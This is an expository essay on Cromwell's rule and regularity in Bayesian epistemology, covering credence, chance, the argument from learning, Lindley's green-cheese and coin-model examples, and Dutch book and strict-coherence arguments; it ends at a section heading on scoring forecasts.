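# Cromwell's Rule and Practical Certainty

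## Degrees of belief and the kinds of possibility

Cromwell's rule is a principle in probability theory that forbids giving a probability of exactly zero or one to a contingent claim, meaning a claim that is true but could have been false, or false but could have been true. The statistician Dennis Lindley, who named the rule, made an exception only for truths and falsehoods of logic. For example, someone about to sit on a kitchen chair will usually say, if asked, that they are certain it will hold. But chairs do collapse now and then, and this one could, so under Cromwell's rule the sitter's probability that it will hold must stay below one, perhaps by a very small amount.

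The chair example raises two questions. Can any contingent claim, including the claim that the chair will hold, have probability one? And if a tiny probability of collapse always remains, how may the sitter treat it? People sit down without inspecting the joints, so in practice they treat the matter as settled. This is called practical certainty. Neither question has a clear answer until we know what the probability measures and in what sense the chair "could" fail.

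### Credence and how evidence moves it

The probability in Cromwell's rule is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. People believe things to different degrees even when they don't assign numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* opens with a philosopher who strongly believes they are alive, is fairly confident they will live until their next conference talk, is less confident that the talk will go well, and strongly disbelieves that it will be about the Mongol Empire.

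Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who treat belief this way, want a person's credences to obey the axioms of probability:

- No credence is below zero.
- The claim that covers every possibility has credence one.
- If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

By the third axiom, the probability of rolling an even number with a fair die is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6, or one half. The axioms also imply that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one, so a ban on credence zero is also a ban on credence one. The axioms require very little beyond this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, someone could give probability one to the claim that a particular sentence rules the universe without breaking any axiom. Cromwell's rule is therefore an extra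 requirement. It is closely related to what philosophers call regularity, the requirement that every possible claim have a probability above zero.

Evidence enters through conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B, provided that the probability of B is above zero:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The probability that a fair die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Conditionalization is the rule that a person who learns E, and nothing more, should replace each credence P(A) with P(A|E). To do this, they set their credence in every possibility that conflicts with E to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to one. If they thought one surviving possibility was twice as likely as another, they still do.

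Bayes' theorem follows from the same definition. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, P(H|E) equals P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). The matching formula for not-H has the same P(E) underneath, so dividing one formula by the other removes it and leaves the odds form:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = (P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)) × (P(H) / P(not-H))

The odds of a hypothesis after the evidence equal its odds before the evidence times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

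Suppose the sitter gives credence 0.01 to the claim that one of the chair's joints has cracked, which is odds of 1 to 99. Then the chair creaks. If a cracked chair creaks under a person's weight 90% of the time and a sound chair 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, and the new credence is 1/12, about 0.083. If the chair also wobbled, and the wobble had the same likelihood ratio and was independent of the creak given whether the joint has cracked, the odds would rise to 81 to 99, a credence of 0.45. A third such sign would raise the credence to 0.88.

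Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The log odds of a claim is the logarithm of P/(1−P). In base ten, the sitter's log odds start at −1.9956, and the creak adds 0.9542, giving −1.0414.

| Credence | Odds | Log odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 to 1 | 6.00 |
| 1 | no finite odds | plus infinity |

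On this scale, credences that look almost identical can be far apart. Moving from 0.50 to 0.51 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.04. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 takes a ratio of about 2, and so does moving from 0.999998 to 0.999999. No finite likelihood ratio can raise a credence from 0.999999 to 1 or lower it from 1, and the case for Cromwell's rule begins with this fact.

Credences also affect decisions. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning £500, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 50 pence. Likewise, a one-in-a-million chance of losing £10 million has an expected cost of £10, and rounding that probability down to zero leaves the £10 out of the calculation.

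### Chance and frequency

A credence is a person's degree of belief. Physicists also use probabilities that don't depend on what anyone believes, such as the probability of roughly 0.0004 that a radium atom decays within a year. Philosophers call these objective probabilities chances.

Chance and credence can differ. In an example from *Interpretations of "probability"*, a page on the explainer website Arbital, someone flips a coin and slaps it against their wrist. The coin has already landed, so the remaining 50% describes the person's ignorance, not the coin. Chance can also change over time while credence stays the same. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis imagined a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every branch. The chance of reaching the center by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns,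 78% at 11:45, and 100% from 11:49, when the walker arrives. A friend outside who hears nothing could reasonably keep a credence of 42% throughout. Cromwell's rule applies to the friend's credence, so saying that the chance of a past event is now one or zero doesn't break it.

Frequency is the share of actual trials that come out a given way, and it can differ from both credence and chance. A fair coin can land heads nine times out of ten. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and a fair coin tossed a million times has a probability of only about 0.0008 of landing heads exactly half the time. If every chair the sitter has used has held, the frequency of collapse in the sitter's experience is zero. That is good evidence that the chance of collapse is low, but it does not make the chance zero.

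What links chance to credence is a rule that Lewis named the Principal Principle. Put simply, a person's credence in A, given that the chance of A is x, should be x. The full statement is:

C(A|XE) = x

Here C is any reasonable credence function from before the evidence came in, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any other evidence that is compatible with X and "admissible". Lewis explained admissibility with examples. Suppose a person is sure that a coin is fair, although its center of mass is off, it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and duplicates of it have landed heads about 90% of the time. The person may be stubborn to stay so sure, but as long as they are, their credence in heads on the next toss should be 50%, because the record bears on the toss only through the chance. Testimony from a reliable witness who saw the coin land heads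 is inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly. After hearing it, the person's credence should move close to 100%, even though the chance just before the toss was 50%.

A person who is unsure of an event's chance should set their credence in the event to the average of the possible chances, weighted by their credence in each. In Lewis's example, someone has credence 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, which is 62%.

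The principle gives one direct reason for some nonzero credences. If the sitter is sure that the chair has a positive physical chance of collapsing, and has no inadmissible evidence, then the sitter's credence in collapse should equal that chance and so be above zero. This reason applies only to claims for which somebody knows the chance, or at least knows that it is positive. Many contingent claims, including most claims about the past, do not meet this condition, so nonzero credence in them needs a different argument.

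### Which possibilities must get more than zero

In *Staying Regular?*, the philosopher Alan Hájek treats regularity as the schema "if X is possible, then the probability of X is positive". Each of the several senses of "possible" yields a different rule.

A claim is logically possible if the laws of logic do not exclude it, and metaphysically possible if things really could have been that way, given the nature of the things involved. Many philosophers hold that nobody could have had different parents and still been the same person. On their view, the claim that you had different parents is logically possible but metaphysically impossible. They say the same of the claim that water is not H2O. Chemists had to discover the composition of water, but if water just is H2O, it could not have been anything else.

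A doxastic possibility for a person is a way things might be that the person has not ruled out. Kenny Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, allows that such a possibility may be metaphysically impossible or perhaps even contradictory. For example, a pupil who has not tried dividing 91 by 7 may leave open that 91 is prime, although 91 is 7 × 13 and could not have been prime.

Weng Hong Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* examines what each version of the rule would require and finds problems with all of them. The logical version, which is close to Lindley's own wording, forbids credence one in anything that logic does not guarantee, including a person's own existence and present experience of, say, blackness. Arguably, a person may rationally be fully sure of both. The metaphysical version has the same problem, and it also permits credence one in the claim that water is H2O.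 A defender of open-mindedness would expect some caution about a fact that people could learn only from experiments.

The doxastic version is too permissive. Tang's example is the claim that no asteroid collided with Earth in 400 BCE. Anyone who firmly believes this has, on one reading, ruled out the alternative, so the rule lets them give the claim credence one. Worse, if giving a claim credence one is enough to rule out its negation, nobody can ever break the rule. Easwaran's formulation avoids this second problem by first specifying a person's doxastic possibilities, separately from their credences. Regularity then says that a rational person has credence one only in what is certain for them. This version does not tell anyone what to be certain of. Deriving Cromwell's rule from it requires the further premise that a rational person never rules out anything logically possible, which someone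 who accepts Easwaran's version could reject.

Tang proposes allowing credence one in a claim only if one can tell without experience that nobody in that position could have credence one in it and be wrong. Credence one in one's own existence passes this test if a person cannot have credences without existing. The asteroid claim and the claim that the chair will hold both fail, because a person could have credence one in either and be wrong. This seems the best statement of what defenders of the rule wanted, although Tang concedes that some cases with infinitely many outcomes still cause difficulty.

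### Feeling certain, having credence one and being entitled to certainty

The sitter who says "I'm certain it will hold" is usually reporting a state of mind, which philosophers call psychological certainty. It doesn't require good evidence. Andrew Moon, in *Certainty*, gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous. In contrast, "It is certain that the bomb went off at noon" implies that there are good grounds for the claim. This is epistemic certainty. Peter Klein (1998), in *Certainty*, requires that a person be fully warranted in the belief and that there be no legitimate ground for doubt at all. Fred's evidence might even make it epistemically certain that some vaccines are safe while he doubts it. Moon adopts the philosopher Bob Beddor's view that a claim is epistemically certain for someone exactly when that person ought to be psychologically certain of it.

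Credence one is a point on a numerical scale, and feeling certain of a claim does not show that a person has credence one in it. Someone may feel certain that the front door is locked but refuse to stake the house on it for a gain of £1, even though the bet's expected value at credence one is a gain of £1. The refusal suggests that the person's credence was slightly below one or that the person dislikes betting. Conversely, the usual theory gives credence one to the claim that an infinitely fine dart will miss a given point on a board, but Tang says a person should not be certain of this, since the dart might land there. Tang suggests that defenders of regularity may have meant certainty all along, in which case their ban should apply to certainty instead of credence one.

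Feeling certain of a belief is also different from being unable to give it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) describes a mother who cannot give up the belief that her son did not commit a murder, yet is tormented by doubt. Other people are supremely convinced of something but drop it when they meet strong evidence against it. Someone who updates by conditionalization, with the ratio definition of conditional probability, cannot drop a claim that has probability one. So the objection that probability one closes the mind does not automatically apply to everyone who says "I'm certain".

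Philosophers also dispute how often such talk is true. Peter Unger, in a 1975 book that Moon discusses, argued that "certain" works like "flat". A flat surface has no bumps, but a microscope reveals bumps on nearly everything, so almost nothing is flat. Likewise, certainty excludes all doubt, so almost nobody is certain of anything. Beddor, following an earlier reply by Lewis, accepts that these words are absolute but holds that context determines which bumps or doubts count. A satellite engineer can't truly call an antenna straight if it has a microscopic dent, but someone repairing a television can. On this account, a person in a kitchen can truly say it is certain that a chair will hold if they have excluded the ways of failing that matter there. An engineer testing the same chair for sale would have to exclude more, even if both had exactly the same credence that it would hold.

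## Cromwell's rule and the argument from learning

On 3 August 1650 Oliver Cromwell, leading an English army in Scotland, wrote to the General Assembly of the Scottish church. The ministers had answered a declaration from the army in words that Cromwell thought hard and subtle, and he complained that they had kept the army's papers from their own people. He asked whether everything they said was "infallibly agreeable to the Word of God", and begged them, "in the bowels of Christ, think it possible you may be mistaken". "Bowels" was an old word for compassion. *Oliver Cromwell on Possibly Being Wrong* reprints the letter in full. Cromwell expressed little doubt in it about his own side, and he expected God to make His will plain to everyone before long. Hanna Allen published the letter in London as *A letter sent to the General Assembly of the kirke of Scotland*, and a surviving copy has the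 date 9 August written on it.

Bayesian theory, as statisticians usually presented it, allowed a person to give probability zero to something possible, and no evidence could then raise that probability. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) found this unreasonably rigid and proposed an extra condition on probabilities, which he suggested "might be called Cromwell's rule".

### What Lindley required

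For a quantity that can take only finitely many values, no value may have probability zero. A true-or-false claim is the simplest case, with two values. If a chair has eight joints, the number of cracked ones can be anything from 0 to 8, and each of these nine numbers must have a probability above zero.

This can't work for a continuous quantity such as the width of a desk, because there are so many exact widths that nearly all of them must have probability zero if probabilities are ordinary numbers. Statisticians describe such a quantity with a density, a curve whose area over any range of values is the probability of that range. For such quantities, Lindley required instead that the density never be zero. He also worded this as a requirement that no open set of values have probability zero. For the desk, this means that any range of possible widths, however narrow, must have a positive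 probability, although the exact width of 4 feet may have probability zero. Negative widths can have probability zero because logic excludes them. Lindley's later book *Understanding Uncertainty* also makes the exception for logic, according to *Cromwell's Law*, on the website Understanding Uncertainty.

Defenders of regularity, the philosophers' form of the rule, disagree about which kind of impossibility justifies a credence of zero. According to Tang, Abner Shimony meant logical impossibility, Lewis meant being true at no possible world, and Robert Stalnaker meant incompatibility with what the person knows. If someone knows that their chair is in the kitchen, Stalnaker's version allows them to give credence zero to its being in the attic, but Shimony's does not. Lewis applied his version only to initial credences, the ones a person has before getting any evidence. On his account, the person's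 credence that the chair is in the attic must start above zero, but it can fall to zero once they learn where the chair is.

### Why a zero never moves

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that P(A) = 0 and that a person learns E, where P(E) is above zero. By the addition axiom, P(A) is the sum of P(A and E) and P(A and not-E). Neither of these can be negative, so both are zero. Therefore:

P(A|E) = P(A and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0

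The person's new credence in A is still zero, so the same steps apply to every later piece of evidence. If P(A) is one, not-A has probability zero and stays there, which keeps A at one. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* gives the same result in odds, since 0 to 1 multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio is still 0 to 1.

Lindley's best-known illustration comes from the second edition of his textbook *Making Decisions*. He advised leaving a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese, even if only one in a million, because otherwise an army of astronauts bringing back samples of the cheese "will leave you unmoved".

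Suppose the samples and the laboratory reports on them are together a billion times more likely if the moon is cheese than if it is rock. Someone with a prior of one in a million starts with odds of 1 to 999,999 in favor of cheese. Multiplying by a billion gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, or a credence of about 0.999. The base-ten log odds rise from about −6 to about +3. Someone who started at zero still has odds of 0 to 1 after the same evidence, and would after a billion times as much evidence.

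The same arithmetic applies when two people disagree. If one scientist gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, an experiment with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in its favor raises these probabilities to 0.9999 and 0.991, so for most purposes they agree. If the second scientist had started at zero, no experiment could have brought them to agreement. Lindley wrote that when one scientist denies with certainty what another thinks possible, they give up the possibility of a critical experiment.

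### A coin model that cannot learn

People rarely announce that they give something probability zero. More often the zero sits inside a model that looks reasonable, and Lindley's main example was of this kind. A scientist is watching a long sequence of ones and zeros and assumes that each digit has a chance of one half of being 1, independently of the others. Every particular sequence of n digits then has probability (1/2)^n. After 100 zeros in a row, the probability that the next digit is 1 is:

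(1/2)^101 / (1/2)^100 = 1/2

These credences break no axiom. But the scientist's forecast would be the same after a million zeros, because the model gives zero probability to every chance other than one half.

Lindley's solution was to treat the chance of a 1 as unknown and give it a probability density that is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that the next digit is a 1 is then close to the share of ones so far. If the density is uniform, this probability is (r + 1)/(n + 2), where r is the number of ones among n digits. After 100 zeros and no ones, it is 1/102, or just under 1%.

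But suppose the digits alternate: 0, 1, 0, 1, .... After 100 digits, 50 are ones, and the formula gives a probability of 51/102, or one half, that the next is a 1, though anyone looking at the sequence would expect a 0. The scientist can fix this with a first-order Markov chain, which lets the chance depend on the previous digit. A 0 followed each of the first 49 ones, so with flat densities the probability of another 1 falls to 1/51. But this model fails on a sequence that repeats 011, because the digit after a 1 is a 1 half the time and a 0 the other half.

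| Model | What the scientist can learn | Repeating pattern that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance fixed at one half | Nothing | 0 |
| One unknown chance for every digit | The overall share of ones | 01 |
| Chance depends on the previous digit | What tends to follow a 0 and a 1 | 011 |
| Chance depends on the previous two digits | What tends to follow each pair | 0111 |

Any model can be extended to a larger one, and each model looks defective compared with the next because it gives zero density to everything that the next one adds.

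The scientist with the fixed chance also cannot detect the problem from their own credences. Statisticians call a person calibrated if a share p of the events they give probability p happen. A. P. Dawid had proved that every Bayesian gives probability one to being calibrated in the long run. This includes the scientist who has said 50% a hundred times and seen no ones, because that scientist's own credences made such a run extremely improbable. A second scientist need not be so sure of the first one's calibration. Lindley thought Bayesians could be sure of one another's calibration only if they followed Cromwell's rule, so that whatever one thinks possible the other does too.

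Since nobody can calculate with every model at once, Lindley advised working with a simple model that has a probability near one, and abandoning it when unexpected data suggest that it was less probable than it seemed. He also proved that treating such a model as true changes the resulting probabilities very little, as long as its probability stays high. For example, someone who fits a straight line to data can treat the line as a special case of a curve whose extra coefficients are probably close to zero, and reconsider those coefficients if the data start to curve.

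Deciding when to abandon a model is harder, because every long sequence is improbable under a chance model. Lindley's test was whether some alternative explains the data and has a reasonable probability. The alternating sequence has such an alternative, but he thought that a sequence with a 1 at every prime-numbered place and a 0 everywhere else does not, and that the scientist can then conclude only that something unusual happened.

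That second verdict seems wrong by his own rule. If 100 digits have a 1 at each of the 25 prime places and a 0 everywhere else, no fixed chance of a 1 gives the sequence a probability above about 4 × 10^−25. If the scientist gives even 10^−15 to the hypothesis that someone is marking the primes on purpose, the odds in favor of that hypothesis end up above a billion to one. With enough digits, any prior probability above zero would be sufficient, however small.

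### The two arguments from learning

In 1980, Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms each defended regularity with two arguments about learning that are easy to confuse with each other. Easwaran separated the arguments and stated their premises.

In one argument, the claim with credence zero is itself what the person learns:

1. A person can learn any claim that they have not ruled out.
2. A rational person who learns B replaces each credence P(A) with P(A|B).
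3. P(A|B) is P(A and B) divided by P(B), so it has no value when P(B) is zero.
4. Learning something cannot leave a rational person with no credences.
5. So a rational person does not have credence zero in any claim that they have not ruled out.

In the other, the person learns something else that ought to count in the claim's favor:

1. If P(A) is zero, then P(A and B) is zero for every B.
2. A rational person who learns B replaces P(A) with P(A|B).
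3. By the ratio definition, P(A|B) is then either zero or undefined.
4. So a person who starts with credence zero in A will never have a high credence in it, whatever they learn.
5. For any claim that a reasonable person has not ruled out, some evidence would give them a high credence in it.
6. So a reasonable person does not have credence zero in any such claim.

The second argument generalizes the green cheese case. Lewis wrote that someone who assigns zero probability to propositions that could be true would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

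Easwaran rejects the third premise of both. The ratio is only one definition of conditional probability. The philosopher Karl Popper took conditional probability as primitive, a basic function of two claims that isn't defined from unconditional probabilities. His axioms keep the multiplication rule, P(A|B) × P(B) = P(A and B), and make P(A|B) defined for every B. When P(B) is above zero, the rule gives the usual ratio. When P(B) is zero, both sides are zero whatever P(A|B) is, so P(A|B) can take any value from 0 to 1 that the other axioms allow. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi developed a similar theory.

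Hájek, who favors this approach, gives a simple reason for it. An infinitely fine dart thrown at the line from 0 to 1 has zero probability of landing exactly on ½. Given that it lands on ½, the probability that it lands there is surely 1, but the ratio formula gives zero divided by zero.

Scientists also routinely update on evidence that had probability zero. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, gives the example of an astronomer who learns an asteroid's velocity and revises the estimate of when it will reach Earth. If velocity is continuous, nearly every exact value had probability zero beforehand. The usual mathematics for such updates comes from Andrei Kolmogorov, who also formulated the standard axioms of probability. He defined conditional probabilities for a whole family of possible findings, such as all the velocities the astronomer might have measured, and required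 their weighted average to equal the unconditional probabilities.

An example in Lindley's paper shows that the answer depends on the family of findings. A point with coordinates X and Y is picked at random in a square with sides of length 1, and it lies on the diagonal, where X equals Y. If someone learns this by measuring the difference X − Y and getting 0, all values of X are equally likely, and the probability that X is above 1/2 is 1/2. If they learn it by measuring the ratio X/Y and getting 1, larger values are likelier, and the probability is 3/4. The probabilities differ because points whose difference is close to 0 form a strip of even width, while points whose ratio is close to 1 form a wedge that widens away from the corner where X and Y are both 0. This is Borel's paradox. A person can therefore update on evidence of probability zero, but they have to say which quantity they measured.

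I find Easwaran's reply convincing against the first argument, but it works only in part against the second. Even on Popper's account, a claim A with credence zero can gain credence only from evidence B that also had credence zero, because the multiplication rule forces P(A|B) to be zero whenever P(B) is above zero. Easwaran answers with a dilemma. If people can learn things of credence zero, the third premise is false. If they can't, it is not stubborn to keep such claims at zero, and the fifth premise is false. He adds that people who give such claims infinitesimal credences have a parallel problem, since only evidence with an infinitesimal credence could make the claims probable.

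The dilemma applies to the dart, because only an infinitely precise measurement could convince anyone that it landed exactly on ½. It doesn't apply to green cheese, because a laboratory report that the samples are cheese ought to move the skeptic. Laboratories sometimes make mistakes and people sometimes play jokes, so the skeptic should have given that report a positive credence all along. On every one of these theories, learning something that had positive credence can't raise the skeptic's credence in the cheese above zero. The argument from learning therefore holds for claims that ordinary evidence could support, including the collapse of a chair and most of the contingent claims that people argue about, but it doesn't establish regularity for every possibility.

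Hájek and Easwaran also use conditional credences to explain how a person can be more confident in a possible claim of credence zero than in a contradiction. Thong (2023) offers a counterexample to this use in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*. It concerns how to rank such claims and does not affect the reply about updating.

### How far the rule reaches

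Cromwell's rule forbids a prior of zero but sets no minimum above it. A prior of 10^−1000 that the moon is made of green cheese satisfies the rule, yet evidence a billion times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false raises that probability only to about 10^−991. For practical purposes, someone with this prior is as closed to the evidence as someone who starts at zero.

A tiny prior does not always prevent learning, however. Any particular sequence of 3,322 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 10^−1000, yet someone who watches the tosses can become almost sure that it occurred. Or suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed. Each head doubles the odds that it is two-headed, so a prior of one in a million reaches about even odds after 20 heads in a row, and a prior of 10^−1000 does so after 3,322, which would take some hours of tossing.

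The factor of a billion in the cheese calculation was generous, because the astronauts could return with convincing fakes even if the moon is rock. If the probability of that is even 1 in 10,000, their samples can be at most 10,000 times likelier on the cheese hypothesis. A prior of one in a million then rises to about 1%, and further samples from the same astronauts add little. The reasoning behind Cromwell's rule therefore supports a stronger but vaguer requirement, that a prior should be large enough for evidence people could obtain to overturn it. Lindley's one in a million may meet that standard, but the argument doesn't produce a particular number.

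The rule is also hard to reconcile with conditionalization, because a person who conditionalizes on E ends up with credence one in E. Rescorla gives the example of a scientist who conditionalizes on the result of an experiment and then learns that a laboratory assistant misreported it. If the scientist updates only with the ratio formula, their credence in the false result stays at one forever, however open-minded they were at the start.

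The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a way of updating in which a person's credence in the evidence can rise or fall without reaching one. This avoids creating new certainties but doesn't remove old ones, because a claim with credence zero also has credence zero conditional on each possible result, and so does any average of those conditional credences. Rescorla proposes conditionalizing in Kolmogorov's way on a correction that had probability zero, which can lower a credence of one. He accepts that this doesn't cover some cases.

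People can also change their minds without following any of these formulas. Lewis assumed that conditionalizing is one reasonable way to learn, but explicitly did not assume that it is the only one. Skyrms allowed that some changes of belief might need rules from outside the theory. Lindley himself thought that a person may judge today how probable something would be if it rained tomorrow, and then judge differently once it does rain, because the experience includes things they had not considered, such as wet clothes. So a person who has given something zero credence could discard all their credences when the astronauts land, and start again.

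This weakens the claim that people who assign something zero probability can never change their minds about it. The argument from learning shows that people who update only by conditionalizing on evidence of positive probability should avoid zeros. It does not apply to anyone willing to start again, but the theory then gives no guidance on when to start again or what credences to start with.

Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, argues that human beings are in this situation anyway. Regularity requires some credence for every coherent hypothesis, including that one is a brain in a vat, and the number of combinations becomes enormous. Thirty yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible sets of answers, and 300 have about 2 × 10^90. The computer scientist George Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, which means roughly that the work tends to grow very rapidly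 as the problem gets larger. Greco concludes that regularity is feasible only for ideal reasoners who see every logical consequence of their beliefs, and that people would lack humility if they took regularity as their model.

Greco replaces regularity with an account of reasoning in two stages. A person first picks out a small set of possibilities that seem relevant to the problem, then reasons about those with probabilities and assigns none to the rest. This is close to Lindley's advice about simple models, except that Lindley kept the rule as a background axiom, while Greco gives it up as a standard for people. Someone about to sit down might consider only that the chair will hold or that it will break. If their hand passes straight through the seat, neither possibility fits, and they need a new list. On Greco's account, open-mindedness is a matter of how well a person draws up such lists,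 and he concedes that this stage is hard to formalize.

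## The arguments from betting, scoring and the meaning of zero

In 1955, twenty-five years before Lindley named his rule, Shimony defended something close to it by asking which bets a person's credences make acceptable. He extended the Dutch book argument, the best-known defense of the axioms of probability, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti.

### Bets that can lose but cannot win

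The Dutch book argument treats a person's credence in a claim as the price at which they would be equally happy to buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true. A credence of 0.6 means a price of 60p. Suppose the sitter has credence 0.6 that the chair will hold and 0.5 that it won't. These add up to 1.1, which breaks the probability axioms. The sitter would pay 60p for a bet that pays £1 if the chair holds and 50p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't, spending £1.10 to get back exactly £1 whatever happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the person but together certain to lose them money.

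Anyone whose prices break the axioms is open to a Dutch book. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices that obey the axioms never allow one, at least with finitely many bets.

An obvious objection is that the sitter can refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that a bookmaker who reversed every bet would give the sitter a sure gain. Hájek, in a survey also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, describes the reply from Skyrms and others that the loss only illustrates an inconsistency. The two bets together are worth exactly £1, but the sitter values them at £1.10, which is a mistake whether or not anybody trades.

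Shimony's extension concerns bets that might lose and can't win. *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (Flaminio 2021) defines a bookmaker's prices as coherent if no choice of bets at those prices guarantees the bookmaker a loss. The prices are strictly coherent if every choice of bets that could lose money for the bookmaker could also make money. Shimony argued that strictly coherent credences must be regular, and Kemeny argued that regular credences are strictly coherent. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who coined the term "strict coherence", concluded from the two results that strict coherence and regularity are equivalent.

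If the sitter gives credence zero to the chair collapsing, the fair price of a £1 bet on collapse is zero, so the sitter should be indifferent between selling the bet for nothing and not selling it. A sitter who sells gains nothing if the chair holds and loses £1 if it collapses. In Skyrms's words, the sitter considers the bet fair although they "can possibly lose it but cannot possibly win it". Refusing is never worse than selling and is sometimes better, so in decision theorists' terms it weakly dominates selling.

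Easwaran states the argument as follows:

1. A rational person considers a bet on A fair to buy or sell when its price equals their credence in A times the stake. They consider it favorable to buy at any lower price and favorable to sell at any higher price.
2. No rational person considers a bet fair or favorable if, as far as they know, they might lose it and can't gain from it.
3. Selling a bet on A for nothing loses money if A is true and never gains any.
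4. So no rational person has credence zero in a claim that they have not ruled out.

The same weakness can exist in credences that include no zeros. Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity*, considers someone who has credences only in "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will rain and be hot tomorrow". Suppose both are 0.5. Neither credence is zero, but together they imply that rain without heat has probability zero. The person will sell a bet that pays £10 on rain for £5, and buy a bet that pays £10 on rain with heat for £5. They lose £10 if it rains and isn't hot, and otherwise break even. Pettigrew proves that such a set of bets always exists when a person's credences can't be extended to a regular probability function.

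This can be shown on a graph with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in rain with heat on the other. The three possible outcomes are the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Coherent credences are the points of the triangle with these corners, including its edges. The person's credences, (0.5, 0.5), lie on the edge that joins (0, 0) to (1, 1), so they give no weight to (1, 0), which is rain without heat. Strictly coherent credences are the points inside the triangle. Flaminio proves the corresponding result for a logic in which events can be true to some degree.

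Easwaran disputes the first premise. He accepts that a rational person buys below the price that matches their credence and sells above it, but denies that they must consider the bet fair at exactly that price. The expected value at that price is zero, so something other than expected value may break the tie. A person with credence zero in collapse can see that someone who buys the bet for nothing might win and can't lose, while someone who sells it for nothing might lose and can't win. They can therefore buy and refuse to sell without changing their credence.

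This weaker premise is enough for the ordinary Dutch book argument, because a sure loss has a definite size and the prices can be adjusted slightly without removing it. The sitter who considered 60p and 50p fair would consider 59p and 49p favorable, and would still lose 8p at those prices. The bet on collapse can't be adjusted this way, because selling it is favorable only at a price above zero, and the sitter can then win that amount.

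Defenders of regularity might insist that every bet must have an exactly fair price. Easwaran answers that they usually want infinitesimal credences for cases such as the infinitely fine dart, and that money doesn't come in infinitesimal amounts. If the credence is infinitesimal, any positive price is too high and zero is too low, so no price is exactly fair.

Hájek agrees that expected value alone can't determine which option is better. In *Staying Regular?*, he compares receiving nothing with receiving a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on ½. Both have an expected value of zero, but the chance of a million dollars is plainly better, which he takes to be a counterexample to expected utility theory as people usually interpret it. In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) develop a theory that allows such preferences. They start from the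 gambles a person is willing to accept, which always include those that might gain and can't lose, and show that the person can have strict preferences even when some events have probability zero.

The reply shows that credence zero doesn't commit anyone to a bet that can only lose. But someone with credence zero in the chair's collapse should still be glad to sell, for a hundredth of a penny, a bet that pays £1 million if it collapses. Most people would refuse, which suggests that their credence in collapse is above zero. This isn't an argument against zero in particular, though, because someone with a credence of 10^−11 should be glad to sell the bet too. Easwaran makes the same point about an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which a person with credence one in a claim should accept a penny on condition that they will be tortured if the claim is false. If the example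 refutes credence one, it also refutes credences very slightly below one.

Hájek further objects in *Dutch Book Arguments* that an ordinary Dutch book dramatizes an inconsistency, but a bet that might lose and can't win does not. Someone who accepts such a bet can agree that the losing outcome is logically possible and be untroubled, because they are completely confident that it won't happen. An omniscient God would be open to such bets and "none the worse for it".

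Tang thinks that the betting argument doesn't apply to God. The argument works only if the person could bet on the claim when it is false. An omniscient God can't bet on a falsehood, and nobody can lose a bet on their own existence, because they would have to exist to make it. So Tang concludes that strict coherence doesn't require Shimony's form of regularity, in which only logical truths may have credence one. Strict coherence does support Tang's own version of the rule, which still covers the chair, because a sitter can bet on a chair and lose.

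The betting arguments also conflict with each other. Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for conditionalization, with bets placed before and after a person learns something. Someone who follows that argument ends up with credence one in their evidence, which violates strict coherence. Hájek reports that the philosopher John Earman saw this as a serious internal problem for Bayesianism. Hájek himself concludes in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012) that strict coherence is untenable.

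The betting argument is much stronger for someone who, like Flaminio's bookmaker, has to post prices and let other people choose which side to take. If the bookmaker prices a possible event at zero, a customer can take the bet for nothing, and the bookmaker may lose and can't win. Easwaran's tie-breaker doesn't help, because the bookmaker can't refuse the bet. So the argument supports a rule for bookmakers, and for forecasters who must honor their forecasts as prices. For an ideal reasoner who may turn bets down, it supports a rule about which bets to refuse, but not a ban on credence zero.

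### Scoring a forecast of zero

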